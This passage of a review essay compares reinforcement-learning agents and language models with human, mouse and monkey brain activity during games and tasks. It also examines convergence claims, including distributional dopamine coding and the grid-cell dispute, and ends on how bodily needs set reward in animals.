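The players' parietal cortex therefore seems to represent two scenes similarly when they require the same move, even if they look very different. The DQN does this only partly. Most of its filters still carried information about the weather, and DQNs play badly when the image's contrast changes in a way that did not occur in training.

### Does a better player make a better model?

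The DQN in these experiments was an early design, and later networks play far better. *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2025) tested whether the later networks also predict human behavior better. The team recorded 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, fed the frames to three networks (the basic DQN, Ape-X and SEED), and used the networks' value estimates to predict the players' button presses. Ape-X differs from the basic DQN mainly in that many copies play at once and pool their experience. SEED adds an LSTM, the kind of memory unit used in the meta-learning networks, and takes its latest reward as an input.

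The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual button presses, after smoothing over about 0.8 seconds. The figures for training and game scores come from Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*.

| Network | Training frames | Score in Breakout | Breakout | Space Invaders | Enduro |
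|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DQN | 60 million | 43 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ape-X | 800 million | 470 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| SEED | 40 billion | 768 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

SEED predicted human brain activity best in all three games, although it plays Breakout far better than the participants in the 2026 study, who averaged about 70 points.

That study scanned a different group of 23 people playing the same games. All three networks predicted activity along the dorsal pathway and in motor regions, as in the earlier experiment. SEED predicted activity better than the other two in every region the team examined, especially the posterior parietal and premotor cortex. Ape-X's predictions were hardly better than the basic DQN's, although it scored eleven times as many points in Breakout. A network that plays better therefore doesn't necessarily resemble the brain more closely.

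The three networks' early layers predicted brain activity about equally well. SEED's advantage came mostly from its fourth layer, which receives the output of its memory unit, an LSTM. Haberland and colleagues suggest that parietal and premotor activity depends on recent events as well as the current screen. Memory could also help because the scanner's signal blurs several seconds together, so features that change slowly may fit it better. SEED also had more units and 50 times as many training frames as Ape-X. The researchers doubt that the amount of training matters much, because they trained the other two networks until their scores stopped improving. Isolating the effect of memory would require training SEED without its LSTM on the same number of frames.

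SEED also showed some of the progression that had been missing before, with early layers relatively more important in early visual cortex and later layers in parietal, premotor and lateral prefrontal cortex. Primary motor cortex did not fit the pattern, because many of its voxels matched the layers closest to the image even though it lies at the output end of the process.

### Networks that imitate a player

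All these networks learned from the game's points. In *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models of brain*, Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to copy each of four players, without any reward. The players spent five to seven hours each in the scanner playing Shinobi III, a game in which a ninja runs, jumps and fights through a level. Each network received the frames its player had seen and learned to predict which of 128 button combinations the player would press.

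The networks predicted the correct combination 62 to 68% of the time in sessions they had not trained on. The team's chance level of 0.8% makes the task look harder than it was, because players spent much of the game just moving right. Networks trained on other players are a better comparison, and they were correct only about 35% of the time. Each network had therefore learned something about its own player's style. One participant, for example, preferred to walk and attack from a distance, while others ran and fought at close range.

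The team then used each network's hidden activity to predict brain activity in 444 regions instead of individual voxels. In the best-predicted regions, the hidden activity accounted for up to 35% of the variation. Predictions were again good in visual cortex, particularly the dorsal pathway, and in regions that control movement and sense the body. A network trained on the same player did significantly better than one trained on the most similar other player in 6%, 35%, 37% and 26% of regions for the four players. The players' own networks also predicted activity better than an untrained network in about 40% of regions, and better than the pixels or button presses alone in about 85%.

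A network therefore does not need to be trained on reward to predict activity in the dorsal pathway well. It can acquire similar features by learning which action human players take after each image. Reward still influences the network indirectly, because those players were trying to win. But the network never received a reward or computed a reward prediction error, so its success cannot be evidence that the brain learned the same features by temporal-difference learning.

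Haberland and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained by reinforcement predicted players' brain activity better than networks trained to imitate players or vision networks did, when the amount and type of data were matched. This supports the idea that training on reward leads to somewhat better features, but the difference is one of degree, and all of these networks predict activity in similar regions.

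### Learners that build theories

Atari games become familiar to participants after a little practice, so the encoding models describe people who already know what to do. People and DQNs differ most when learning a new game. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov and colleagues (2023) scanned 32 people while each learned six games they had never seen, playing nine one-minute levels per game. The objects were coloured shapes that gave no hint of what they did, so players had to discover the rules by trying things.

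Tomov and colleagues compared a version of the DQN with an agent called EMPA, which learns explicit theories. EMPA starts with a vocabulary of possible rules, such as "one object blocks another" or "touching a certain colour wins the level". After each event, it updates the probability of each set of rules. It then uses the most likely rules to simulate sequences of actions and picks a good one. If a green block destroys the player, EMPA can avoid every green block from then on, whereas a DQN adjusts its weights slightly and needs many more collisions to learn to avoid them. The researchers reported signs of such theories in the prefrontal cortex, and signs of the theories being updated in prefrontal and visual regions.

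EMPA clearly plays better than the DQN. Using the same games, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reason to Play* that people solved 75% of levels, EMPA 64% and the DQN 28%, even though the DQN had far more experience. However, EMPA has a large advantage because its designers built in the kinds of rules a game can have, so it only has to work out which ones apply.

It is less certain how much better EMPA predicts brain activity than the DQN does. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, reanalysed the scans and reported an average correlation across the cortex of 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for the DQN. But they represented EMPA by eight numbers at each moment, including how surprising the last event was and whether the theory had changed, and the DQN only by how often it chose each action.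 They did not use the DQN's hidden layers, which had predicted brain activity in the Atari studies. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a DQN's representations resemble the brain's.

The same study also tested models trained on images and text, which were given the game's frames but no instructions, and found a correlation of 0.029. This was significantly higher than for EMPA or the DQN, even when the team reduced the models' activity to eight features. The correlation is still tiny, accounting for less than 0.1% of the variation, partly because it is averaged over the whole cortex, including areas the game may not have engaged.

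Botos and colleagues tested the DQN more fairly by tuning it separately for each game and using its internal activity to predict brain activity. They also tested EfficientZero, a reinforcement learner that plans with a learned model of the game, and eight language models that write out their reasoning before they act. The language models received a text description of the screen and learned each game from context, with their weights frozen. They predicted brain activity, both in the cortex and below it, about ten times as well as the two reinforcement learners. They also predicted it more than six times as well as language models of the same design with random weights, so the result depends on what they had learned in training.

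Most of this advantage came from how the models represented the current state of the game rather than from their later reasoning about what to do. This fits the Atari findings, where the brain and the network shared information about where the relevant objects were. Developers typically use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to train these language models to reason, but the points in these games did not change the models' weights. A DQN may be a reasonable model of how a practised player perceives a game but a poor model of how a beginner learns it.

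### Mice with a joystick

Brain scanners average over many neurons, and none of the human studies changed what the players were rewarded for. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, could record single cells and alter the reward in mice. The thirsty mice used a joystick to steer a lit object around a square arena 10 cm wide, and received a drop of water when the object reached a zone in the middle. The team trained artificial agents on a simulation of the task with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one output learns a policy and another learns to estimate value. They tried 1,620 versions and focused on the one that performed best.

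As the agent learned, more of its units followed the value estimate or the policy. Training also increased the share of cells that did so in several parts of the mouse cortex. In expert mice, these cells tended to be most common in the posterior parietal cortex, although not every difference from other regions was statistically significant. Across the cortex, 17.4% of the cells that responded to both position and direction matched the policy, compared with 5.6% expected by chance. The evidence for value was weaker. Among position-sensitive cells, 22.9% matched the value estimate, compared with 17.9% expected by chance.

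A cell that matches the value estimate in this task may really be tracking something else. Only the central zone gives water, so the value of a position is just the average discount for the time it takes to get there:

V = average of γ^(time left until the reward)

A cell that fires more as the object nears the centre would look like a value cell even if it responded only to distance. To separate value from distance, the team gave 10 μl of water in one half of the zone and 1 μl in the other. More cells then had preferred positions on the side with the larger reward, and the agent's units shifted in the same way, which distance alone cannot explain.

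Silencing the posterior parietal cortex with light lowered the mice's success to 77% of its normal level, while silencing two other regions had little effect. The region therefore helps with the task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mice needed it for its value signals or for seeing where the object was. Suhaimi and colleagues also point out that learning from errors in predicting sensory events, rather than reward, could have produced some of the activity that resembled the agent's.

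### From perception to valuation

To play well, both a brain and a network have to turn a changing image into information about the objects that matter for the next move. The human studies support the idea that the brain's dorsal pathway carries information that these networks also extract. Much less is known about whether the networks' value estimates resemble those in the brain's reward circuits.

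Cross and colleagues tested the DQN's output as well as its hidden layers. At each moment, they took the value estimates for moving left and right, subtracted the average estimate for all actions from each, and used the larger result to predict brain activity. This measure predicted activity in motor or premotor regions in all six people for Enduro, five for Pong and three for Space Invaders. Primary visual cortex also showed an effect. They reported no such match in the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobe), where many neuroscientists would look first for value.

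That absence is not good evidence against a match there, because subtracting the average removes information about how good the whole situation is. Suppose a game has only two actions, with value estimates of 10 and 8 in one situation and 2 and 0 in another. Subtracting the average leaves 1 and −1 both times, although the expected reward is much higher in the first situation. The measure shows how much better one move is than the other, which is useful for preparing a movement, but a region that tracked the value of the whole situation would not show up.

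Later studies leave the same gap. Haberland and colleagues compared regions in detail only within the cortex. Kemtur and colleagues found poor predictions below the cortex, but their scanning method picks up little signal there. The language models that predicted activity in those regions better had not learned value estimates from the games' points, so their success is not evidence of a shared calculation of value.

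The Enduro experiment shows how easily the match in perception can hide a difference in what a person and a network pursue. Once a player has overtaken 200 cars, flags appear on the scoreboard and the game gives no more points until the next day begins. The DQN recognised the flags and predicted a reward of 0, which made its value estimates useless, but the participants still had to keep driving and avoid other cars. Cross and colleagues therefore pasted the same scoreboard into every frame before feeding the frames to the network.

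The score in the network's input never changed, so a filter that detected the score had almost nothing to respond to. That filter was among the worst predictors of brain activity in five of the six people, but this is weak evidence that the brain ignores a display that changes with reward but does not help with driving.

A better test of valuation would keep the images the same and change what earns points. In a racing game, one group could earn points for overtaking cars and another for staying close behind them, and researchers could train one network on each rule. Both networks should predict parietal activity in both groups, since all players need to know where the cars are. If the reward circuits compute something like the networks' value estimates, activity there should match only the estimates of the network trained on the player's own rule.

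## Did brains and AI converge, or did researchers find what they looked for?

Convergence means that two independent processes reached the same solution. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately, which suggests that the design is a good way to see. If evolution and engineers had separately arrived at the same way of learning from reward, that would suggest it is a good way to learn. The resemblance is much weaker evidence if the engineers took the idea from animals, or if researchers tried many comparisons and reported only the ones that worked.

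### Where the algorithms came from

Temporal-difference learning drew on research on animals. Its error is the Rescorla-Wagner error with an added term for the value predicted at the next moment, and Subramanian and colleagues present it as filling the gaps in that older model of animal learning. For example, it explains why an animal that knows a light predicts food will also learn to respond to a tone that predicts only the light.

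The equation for δ, the prediction error that neuroscientists found in dopamine recordings, was therefore derived from one that already described animal behaviour. The finding was still a real discovery, because the older model didn't imply that a particular kind of cell would carry the error. But it is stronger evidence for a psychological theory than for convergence between engineering and evolution.

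One sign of independent invention is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which Subramanian and colleagues identify as the first use of temporal-difference learning in a machine. It came more than a decade before the Rescorla-Wagner model. However, the general theory that neuroscientists later applied to dopamine grew out of research on animal learning.

Jensen describes a tight link between reinforcement learning theory and neuroscience experiments throughout this history. When Amo and colleagues saw the dopamine response move gradually from reward to cue, they called it a "long-sought link" with the algorithm, according to Medical Xpress' *Study draws new link between dopamine-based reward learning and machine learning* (2022). Recordings had seemed to contradict this prediction for years, so confirming it is stronger evidence than fitting data that were already known. But researchers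 were looking for the shift because the algorithm predicted it.

### Why distributional learning is a better candidate

Engineers developed distributional agents to play Atari games better and did not get the idea from dopamine cells. As late as 2016, Eshel and colleagues reported "striking homogeneity" among those cells. Distributional learning adds to the older theory a set of different predictions, learned with unequal weights for good and bad surprises, and engineers developed only that addition independently.

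The theory also predicted that the same cells would have different reversal points, that their responses to good and bad surprises would be unequal, and that these two properties would be correlated. In their supplement, Dabney and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with simpler models. For example, adding a fixed bias to each cell only when the reward arrives gives the cells different reversal points but doesn't produce the correlation. None of the simpler models produced all the results, although later efficient-coding and normalisation models from other researchers do produce the correlation.

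Similar problems can favour similar solutions, and another experiment in the supplement suggests why distributional learning might help a brain. A network saw a picture of a dog or a bird and had to predict the reward that followed. Birds always brought a reward of 1, while dogs brought −1 or 3 with equal chance, so both were worth 1 on average. An ordinary learner predicts only the average, so it did not need to tell the animals apart, whereas a distributional learner had to do so to predict the distribution of rewards. When dogs began to bring 3 every time, the distributional learner adjusted much faster. Its advantage shrank greatly when the researchers replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships, for which it had not learned useful features.

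An animal also has to learn which features of a scene matter before it knows what they will be worth. Evolution could therefore have favoured distributional learning for the same reason it helps an Atari agent. But the experiment used one small artificial task, and nobody has shown that distributional errors improve an animal's representations in this way.

The improvement in game scores shows that learning a distribution is useful, but it doesn't single out the learning rule that researchers looked for in the dopamine study. C51, which doesn't use unequal learning rates, also far outscored the ordinary DQN.

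Later work extended the test to other regions and another species. The strongest example is Muller and colleagues' study of the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, which was, to their knowledge, the first to test the theory's predictions about how cells learn over time. They found that cells there learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, which a false match in mouse dopamine cells would not explain.

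### Looking with the algorithm in hand

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say the question behind the dopamine study was "Is distributional TD used in the brain?" Five of the study's seven authors worked at DeepMind, and two of them, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, had helped build the first distributional Atari agents. They knew what pattern to look for and had an interest in finding it.

A theory also guided the earlier interpretation of the same cells. Eshel and colleagues argued that differences between dopamine cells would weaken a signal meant for the whole brain, and they found a response curve that the cells shared. Naoshige Uchida was an author of both papers. The differences were already in the data and are reliable from one half of the trials to the other, so the second team did not imagine them. But Schütt and colleagues then searched the recordings with a third theory and found further patterns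 in the cells' gain and slope, so a rich set of recordings can contain some support for several theories at once.

The researchers also had some freedom in how they made the comparison. Quantile agents respond only to the sign of an error, and the researchers write in the supplement that it is physiologically implausible for dopamine cells to fire this way. They used expectiles instead, partly because the cells' responses were close to linear on each side of the reversal point. Other choices gave similar results, so the choice of expectiles probably mattered little.

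The team could also choose where in the model to put the unequal weighting. In its main model, the dopamine cells respond unequally to good and bad surprises. But the supplement explains that the mathematics works equally well if the cells respond equally and the synapses that receive dopamine do the weighting. In that version, a cell's reversal point would not be correlated with the asymmetry of its firing, so finding no correlation would have counted against the main model of distributional learning but not against this alternative.

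In 2009, Kurth-Nelson and Redish presented a model made of many small learners, whose error signal matches dopamine recordings from standard conditioning tasks. The signals of ordinary temporal-difference models match them too, so a fit to these experiments does little to show which model better describes the brain.

### How selection produces matches

Deep reinforcement learning includes many techniques, and researchers can look for each of them in the brain. Suppose they test ten techniques that have no real neural counterpart, and each has a 20% chance of matching the recordings by accident. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the average number of false matches is two. If only the matches are published, readers will see two successes on average and won't learn about the other eight tests.

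Requiring several results from the same technique makes accidents rarer:

| Results required | Chance that one technique passes by accident | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8% |

This is why the combined results in dopamine cells are more convincing than the differences in reversal points alone. But the table relies on the results being independent. In the normalisation model, a single curved response produces both the varied reversal points and their correlation with asymmetry, so finding both is weaker evidence than the second row suggests.

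The rate of false matches is unknown because there is no public record of the AI methods that researchers compared with the brain and rejected. Subramanian and colleagues pair reinforcement learning concepts in a table with the work that validates them in animals. A similar table of concepts that failed such comparisons would be just as useful.

Their review does mention one failure. Some algorithms link an action to a distant reward through a series of intermediate states, and the review rejects this as a model of the brain because it did not fit dopamine recordings. Yet Amo and colleagues reported a prediction error that shifts gradually earlier during the wait for a reward, which is what a learner with such states would produce, so reported failures need checking as well as successes.

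### The grid-cell dispute

In research on navigation, critics traced a claimed convergence to the way researchers had set up their networks. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal reaches any of the points in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice shifted to different positions, while the spacing of the lattice differs between modules. Place cells, in the hippocampus, usually fire in just one or a few places. Grid cells help with path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements.

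In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in artificial networks trained to path integrate. One group's network was part of a large reinforcement learning model. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported similar units even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, given suitable training settings. If so many networks had developed the brain's pattern on their own, this would have been strong evidence of convergence.

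*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each received the velocity of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to report the animal's position. Most learned to report it to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though the team counted a network as a success if it had just one such unit.

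Whether the networks developed grids depended on what they had to output. Networks that output coordinates did not develop grids. Neither did networks that output the activity of simulated place cells, if each cell had a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared when the researchers surrounded each bump with a ring of inhibition, which real place cells do not have.

The ring matters because training favours the strongest repeating waves in the target. In one dimension, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is

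strength = a₁s₁ × exp(−s₁²k²/2) − a₂s₂ × exp(−s₂²k²/2)

Here a₁ and s₁ are the height and width of the bump, and a₂ and s₂ are those of the inhibition. Suppose the bump has height 1 and width 1. Without inhibition, the strength is 1 at k = 0 and 0.61 at k = 1, so the strongest "wave" is a flat line. With inhibition of height 0.5 and width 2, the strength is 0 at k = 0, 0.47 at k = 1 and 0.13 at k = 2. Now a repeating wave is strongest, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice.

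The width the researchers had chosen therefore determined the spacing of the lattice. Each network also developed only one module, whereas an animal has several. When the team made the simulated place cells more realistic, with varied sizes and several fields each, the networks still tracked position but the grids disappeared.

### The replies

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defend a version of the original claim. One of their main findings is that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. Their theory also explains why the ring of inhibition matters. In a reply to the 2022 critique, they argued that the theory already accounted for the networks that had failed. They released code in which simple bumps produced square lattices.

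Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that those lattices depended on randomly switching off many units during training. When fewer units were switched off, the lattices disappeared, but the networks were no worse at path integration. They also pointed out that networks with no information about movement can develop grids when trained on targets with the inhibitory ring, so path integration cannot be what produces the grids. In another paper that year, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, the critics concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

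Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, give a more favourable view of the field. They don't consider the need for particular settings a fatal problem, since a brain could use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells more serious. They find that path integration does matter. Networks trained only to represent position well can develop hexagonal lattices, but with two orientations 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in animals.

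They then worked out which code is best under different requirements when cells are scarce:

| How position is read from the cells | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear readout | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

This is a better argument for convergence than the early networks provided, because it specifies when grids should not appear. With plenty of cells, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases.

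Even a matching pattern can come from a different mechanism. In animals, cells tuned to both position and heading appear to shift activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. Standard recurrent networks instead track position with units that fire in parallel bands, and they can do so without their grid cells. Hand-built models can reproduce the animal mechanism, and some also produce several grid-cell modules. But no model that derives grid cells from the function they serve has yet reproduced both.

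According to a public review of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, researchers can fix the biological constraints and test whether a proposed function produces grids, or take the function as known and look for the constraints. If they adjust both until grids appear, the result doesn't establish the function or the constraints.

### A good prediction from the wrong network

The dispute also bears on the encoding models in the game-playing studies. Networks with few grid cells had predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggested that such networks may simply give a regression more varied features to combine. They measured this variety as

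effective dimensions = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

where each variance measures how much the network's activity varies along one independent direction. Four equal variances give 4 effective dimensions. If one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, the answer is about 1.06. Across the networks they tested, more effective dimensions went with better predictions. They cautioned that this was preliminary evidence, but other groups reported a similar relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

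Cross and colleagues reduced each layer of their DQN to 100 features, but two sets of 100 features can differ greatly in their number of effective dimensions. Some of the DQN's advantage over other networks could therefore come from richer features rather than a closer resemblance to the brain.

### What has no accepted counterpart

Several parts of deep reinforcement learning, most famously backpropagation, have no accepted equivalent in the brain. A standard DQN also learns from the value estimates of an older, frozen copy of itself, so that its target does not shift with every update. Double DQN uses two networks to keep value estimates from drifting too high. In their supplement, Dabney and colleagues describe double DQN as one of the advances that researchers considered a step change in performance. Since a technique with no accepted equivalent in the brain can improve performance that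 much, success in games is a poor guide to what the brain uses.

Experience replay in a DQN only partly matches replay in the brain, and the shared name makes them sound more alike than they are. Cells in the rodent hippocampus replay past routes, and a DQN retrains on stored experience. But a DQN can only reuse what it has stored, while Subramanian and colleagues note that the hippocampus also plays out routes the animal has never taken and can arrange events in the order an internal model predicts.

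### What a fair test would look like

Before examining the recordings, researchers could choose which algorithms to test, which cells and time window to use, and how each algorithm's signals should correspond to firing. They could then publish the result for every algorithm, including the failures. The algorithms tested should include rival models from neuroscience, such as efficient coding and normalisation, and each model should have similar freedom to fit the data.

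Researchers need to test the analysis on a case where they know the answer, for example by simulating recordings from a learner with a known algorithm and checking whether the method identifies that algorithm. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study by Han and others that ran this kind of test on regressions between networks. The regressions identified the correct network poorly, even though it was among the candidates.

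Predicting something nobody has yet observed would be even more convincing. Older, hand-built models of grid cells predicted that pairs of cells would keep the same relationship across environments and behavioural states, and experiments later confirmed this. Schaeffer and colleagues want deep learning models to meet the same standard. Hattori and colleagues' experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex comes close to meeting it for meta-reinforcement learning, because the theory had already implied the experiment's main results.

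Some work from 2025 and 2026 meets part of this standard. Botos and colleagues tested several kinds of model on the same brain scans and included untrained language models, which partly addresses the worry about richer features. Haberland and colleagues reported results for both the network that brought an improvement and the one that brought almost none. For dopamine, Sousa reported one adjustment of discount factors that appeared and another that did not appear reliably. None of these studies tested a full range of reward-learning algorithms on new dopamine recordings, so nobody yet knows how many would fail where distributional learning succeeded.

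## What sets the reward in an animal and in an artificial agent?

Every algorithm compared so far takes the reward, r, as given. The developers of an artificial agent supply the code or separate network that computes r. In an animal, much of r depends on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes how these regions and the spinal cord continuously monitor the body's energy, salt, water and temperature.

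### Food and water

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, partly because of hypothalamic cells called AgRP neurons, which become active when the body lacks food. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, switched these cells on in mice. The mice then released much more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens when food appeared, but less in response to cocaine. Switching the cells on did not raise dopamine by itself, so hunger seems to change how much reward food gives without being a reward itself. AgRP neurons do not connect directly to dopamine cells. They act mainly through another part of the hypothalamus, and switching them on roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine cells.

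In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. Most individual dopamine cells responded to both tones, but dopamine activity peaked higher after the tone for whatever the mice lacked. In hungry mice, it peaked at 7.6 standard deviations above baseline after the food tone and 4.6 after the water tone. In thirsty mice, the peaks were 4.4 for food and 8.4 for water.

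Dopamine cells also respond to the effects of a drink on the body. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) found that 22% of cells responded while thirsty mice licked water, and 39% became active about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, as the water entered the blood. Mice learned to prefer the more rehydrating of two fluids, but not if the team silenced their dopamine cells after they drank. Taste may therefore act as an early estimate of reward, which the body later corrects.

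### Warmth, pain and company

Temperature follows the same pattern, since warmth is more rewarding to a cold animal and coolness to a hot one (*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*). Pain can compete with hunger. Its signals pass through the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay, and when Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated pain-responsive cells there that connect to the hypothalamus, mice ate less often and worked less for food (*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*). Hunger can also weaken the pain of inflammation, according to *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain*.

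Social contact seems to work like a bodily need too. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought at the reunion, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. One group of hypothalamic cells was active during isolation. Another group, which connects to the first and probably inhibits it, was active at the reunion, when dopamine also rose in the nucleus accumbens. When the team activated the isolation cells in mice living in groups, the mice sought more contact, but they avoided the chamber where the cells were activated.

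The mice detected company largely by touch. Those that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced their need for contact, but running through a bare tunnel did not. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the recorded isolation cells, even though no other mouse was there. Mice of a second strain did not prefer the cloth, so the importance of touch may vary between strains.

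### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose one formula for bodily rewards. They describe the body's state as a list of levels, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a set point that the body tries to maintain. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from its set points:

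D = (sum over needs of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

The numbers n and m set how quickly the drive grows. If n = 4, m = 2 and an animal is 3 units short of water, its drive is the square root of 3⁴, which is 9. A drink that supplies one unit lowers the drive from 9 to 4, so the reward is 5.

| Drink | Water shortage before and after | Reward, animal not hungry | Reward, animal also 4 units short of food |
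|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 → 2 | 5 | 1.87 |
| Second | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Third | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0 → 1 too much | −1 | −0.03 |

Each drink is worth less than the one before, and the fourth is a punishment because it overshoots the set point. Hunger reduces both the reward from the first three drinks and the punishment from the fourth. The weaker response to cocaine in Bacharach and colleagues' mice is loosely consistent with this, but Mamaligas and colleagues found that switching on AgRP neurons had no significant effect on responses to the water tone. Those mice were not thirsty, though, so the formula would predict only a small drop.

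Under the formula, an animal should also avoid risk. One certain drink is worth 5 to the thirsty animal, while an equal chance of no drink or two drinks is worth (0 + 8)/2 = 4. The monkeys in Alikaya and colleagues' review did avoid risk when the stakes were high, but they preferred to gamble when the stakes were low.

Keramati and Gutkin add a fourth reason to discount future rewards to the three that Jensen lists. If the animal lets its shortage grow from 3 to 4 and then drinks until it is back to 3, the rewards are −7 and 7. Without discounting they cancel, so the detour doesn't lower the total reward, however dangerous it is. With γ = 0.9, the total is −7 + 0.9 × 7 = −0.7. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, with earlier deviations counting for more.

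An animal can't wait for digestion to reveal a drink's value, so the theory assumes that it estimates the drink's effect from taste. This could explain why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories. In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for water delivered directly to the stomach. Grove and colleagues' mice did learn from what happened after drinking, but they had tasted the fluids, so they could link the benefit to a taste.

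### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a bodily need can change an animal's response to a cue without new learning. Each time one metal lever slid out of the wall, a device squirted water three times as salty as the sea into a rat's mouth. A second lever signaled sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The 12 rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

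After at least 50 of these pairings, the team injected drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their responses to the other two levers did not change. The salt lever lost much of its appeal once the rats' salt levels returned to normal.

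This is hard to explain if the rats had stored only a value estimate for the lever. Suppose the salty squirt counts as −10 and the estimate has settled at that value. The drug injections provide no new outcome to learn from, so the estimate stays at −10. If salt now counts as 10, the first taste produces an error of 20, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate only to −8. The estimate becomes positive after seven tastes, but the rats needed none. A deep network that received the body's salt level as an input could learn that the lever's value depends on it, but only from experience of both states. These rats did not have that experience.

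*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the current bodily state adjusts a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue. The sugar lever's appeal did not change, so the adjustment can't apply to all cues alike, and the brain has to know which lever predicts salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats used a form of model-based learning, in which the lever reminded them of the salt and the brain recalculated salt's value. They point out that an ordinary model-based learner would also fail if it used the remembered value of salt, because salt this strong had always been disgusting.

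The homeostatic formula can avoid this problem because a learner that expects one unit of salt can calculate the reward from its current state. With the same n and m as before, the reward is −1 at the set point and 5 when the body is 3 units short. The rat would learn what the lever predicts, while the set point would be innate. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their learner that predicts outcomes this way.

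### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge interpret the rats' approach as *wanting*, the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour. They distinguish it from *liking*, the pleasure of the reward, which they judge from a rat's face and paws. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, and gape after something disgusting. An animal could want something more without enjoying it more, which Berridge and others think happens in addiction.

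In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the salt experiment) argued that dopamine is responsible for wanting, not for pleasure or for learning about reward. Their view conflicts with the reward prediction error theory. The salt experiment doesn't settle the matter, because although the cue and the salt deficiency together increased a marker of neural activity in the region that contains dopamine cells, this doesn't show that dopamine caused the approach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left rodents' appetite for salt unchanged.

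The experiment also did not separate wanting from liking. Over 80% of the rats made some of the facial movements of liking before the lever withdrew, and when salt came, they made about 40 times as many as on earlier days. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that wanting normally controls liking. Rolls and Berridge disagree partly because they define wanting differently. Rolls counts hunger itself as wanting, whereas Berridge means the pull of food or its cue.

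A DQN's value estimates determine which action it takes, which is something like wanting. Nothing in its design corresponds to liking, because the reward is only a number used to calculate an error.

### Where an artificial agent's reward comes from

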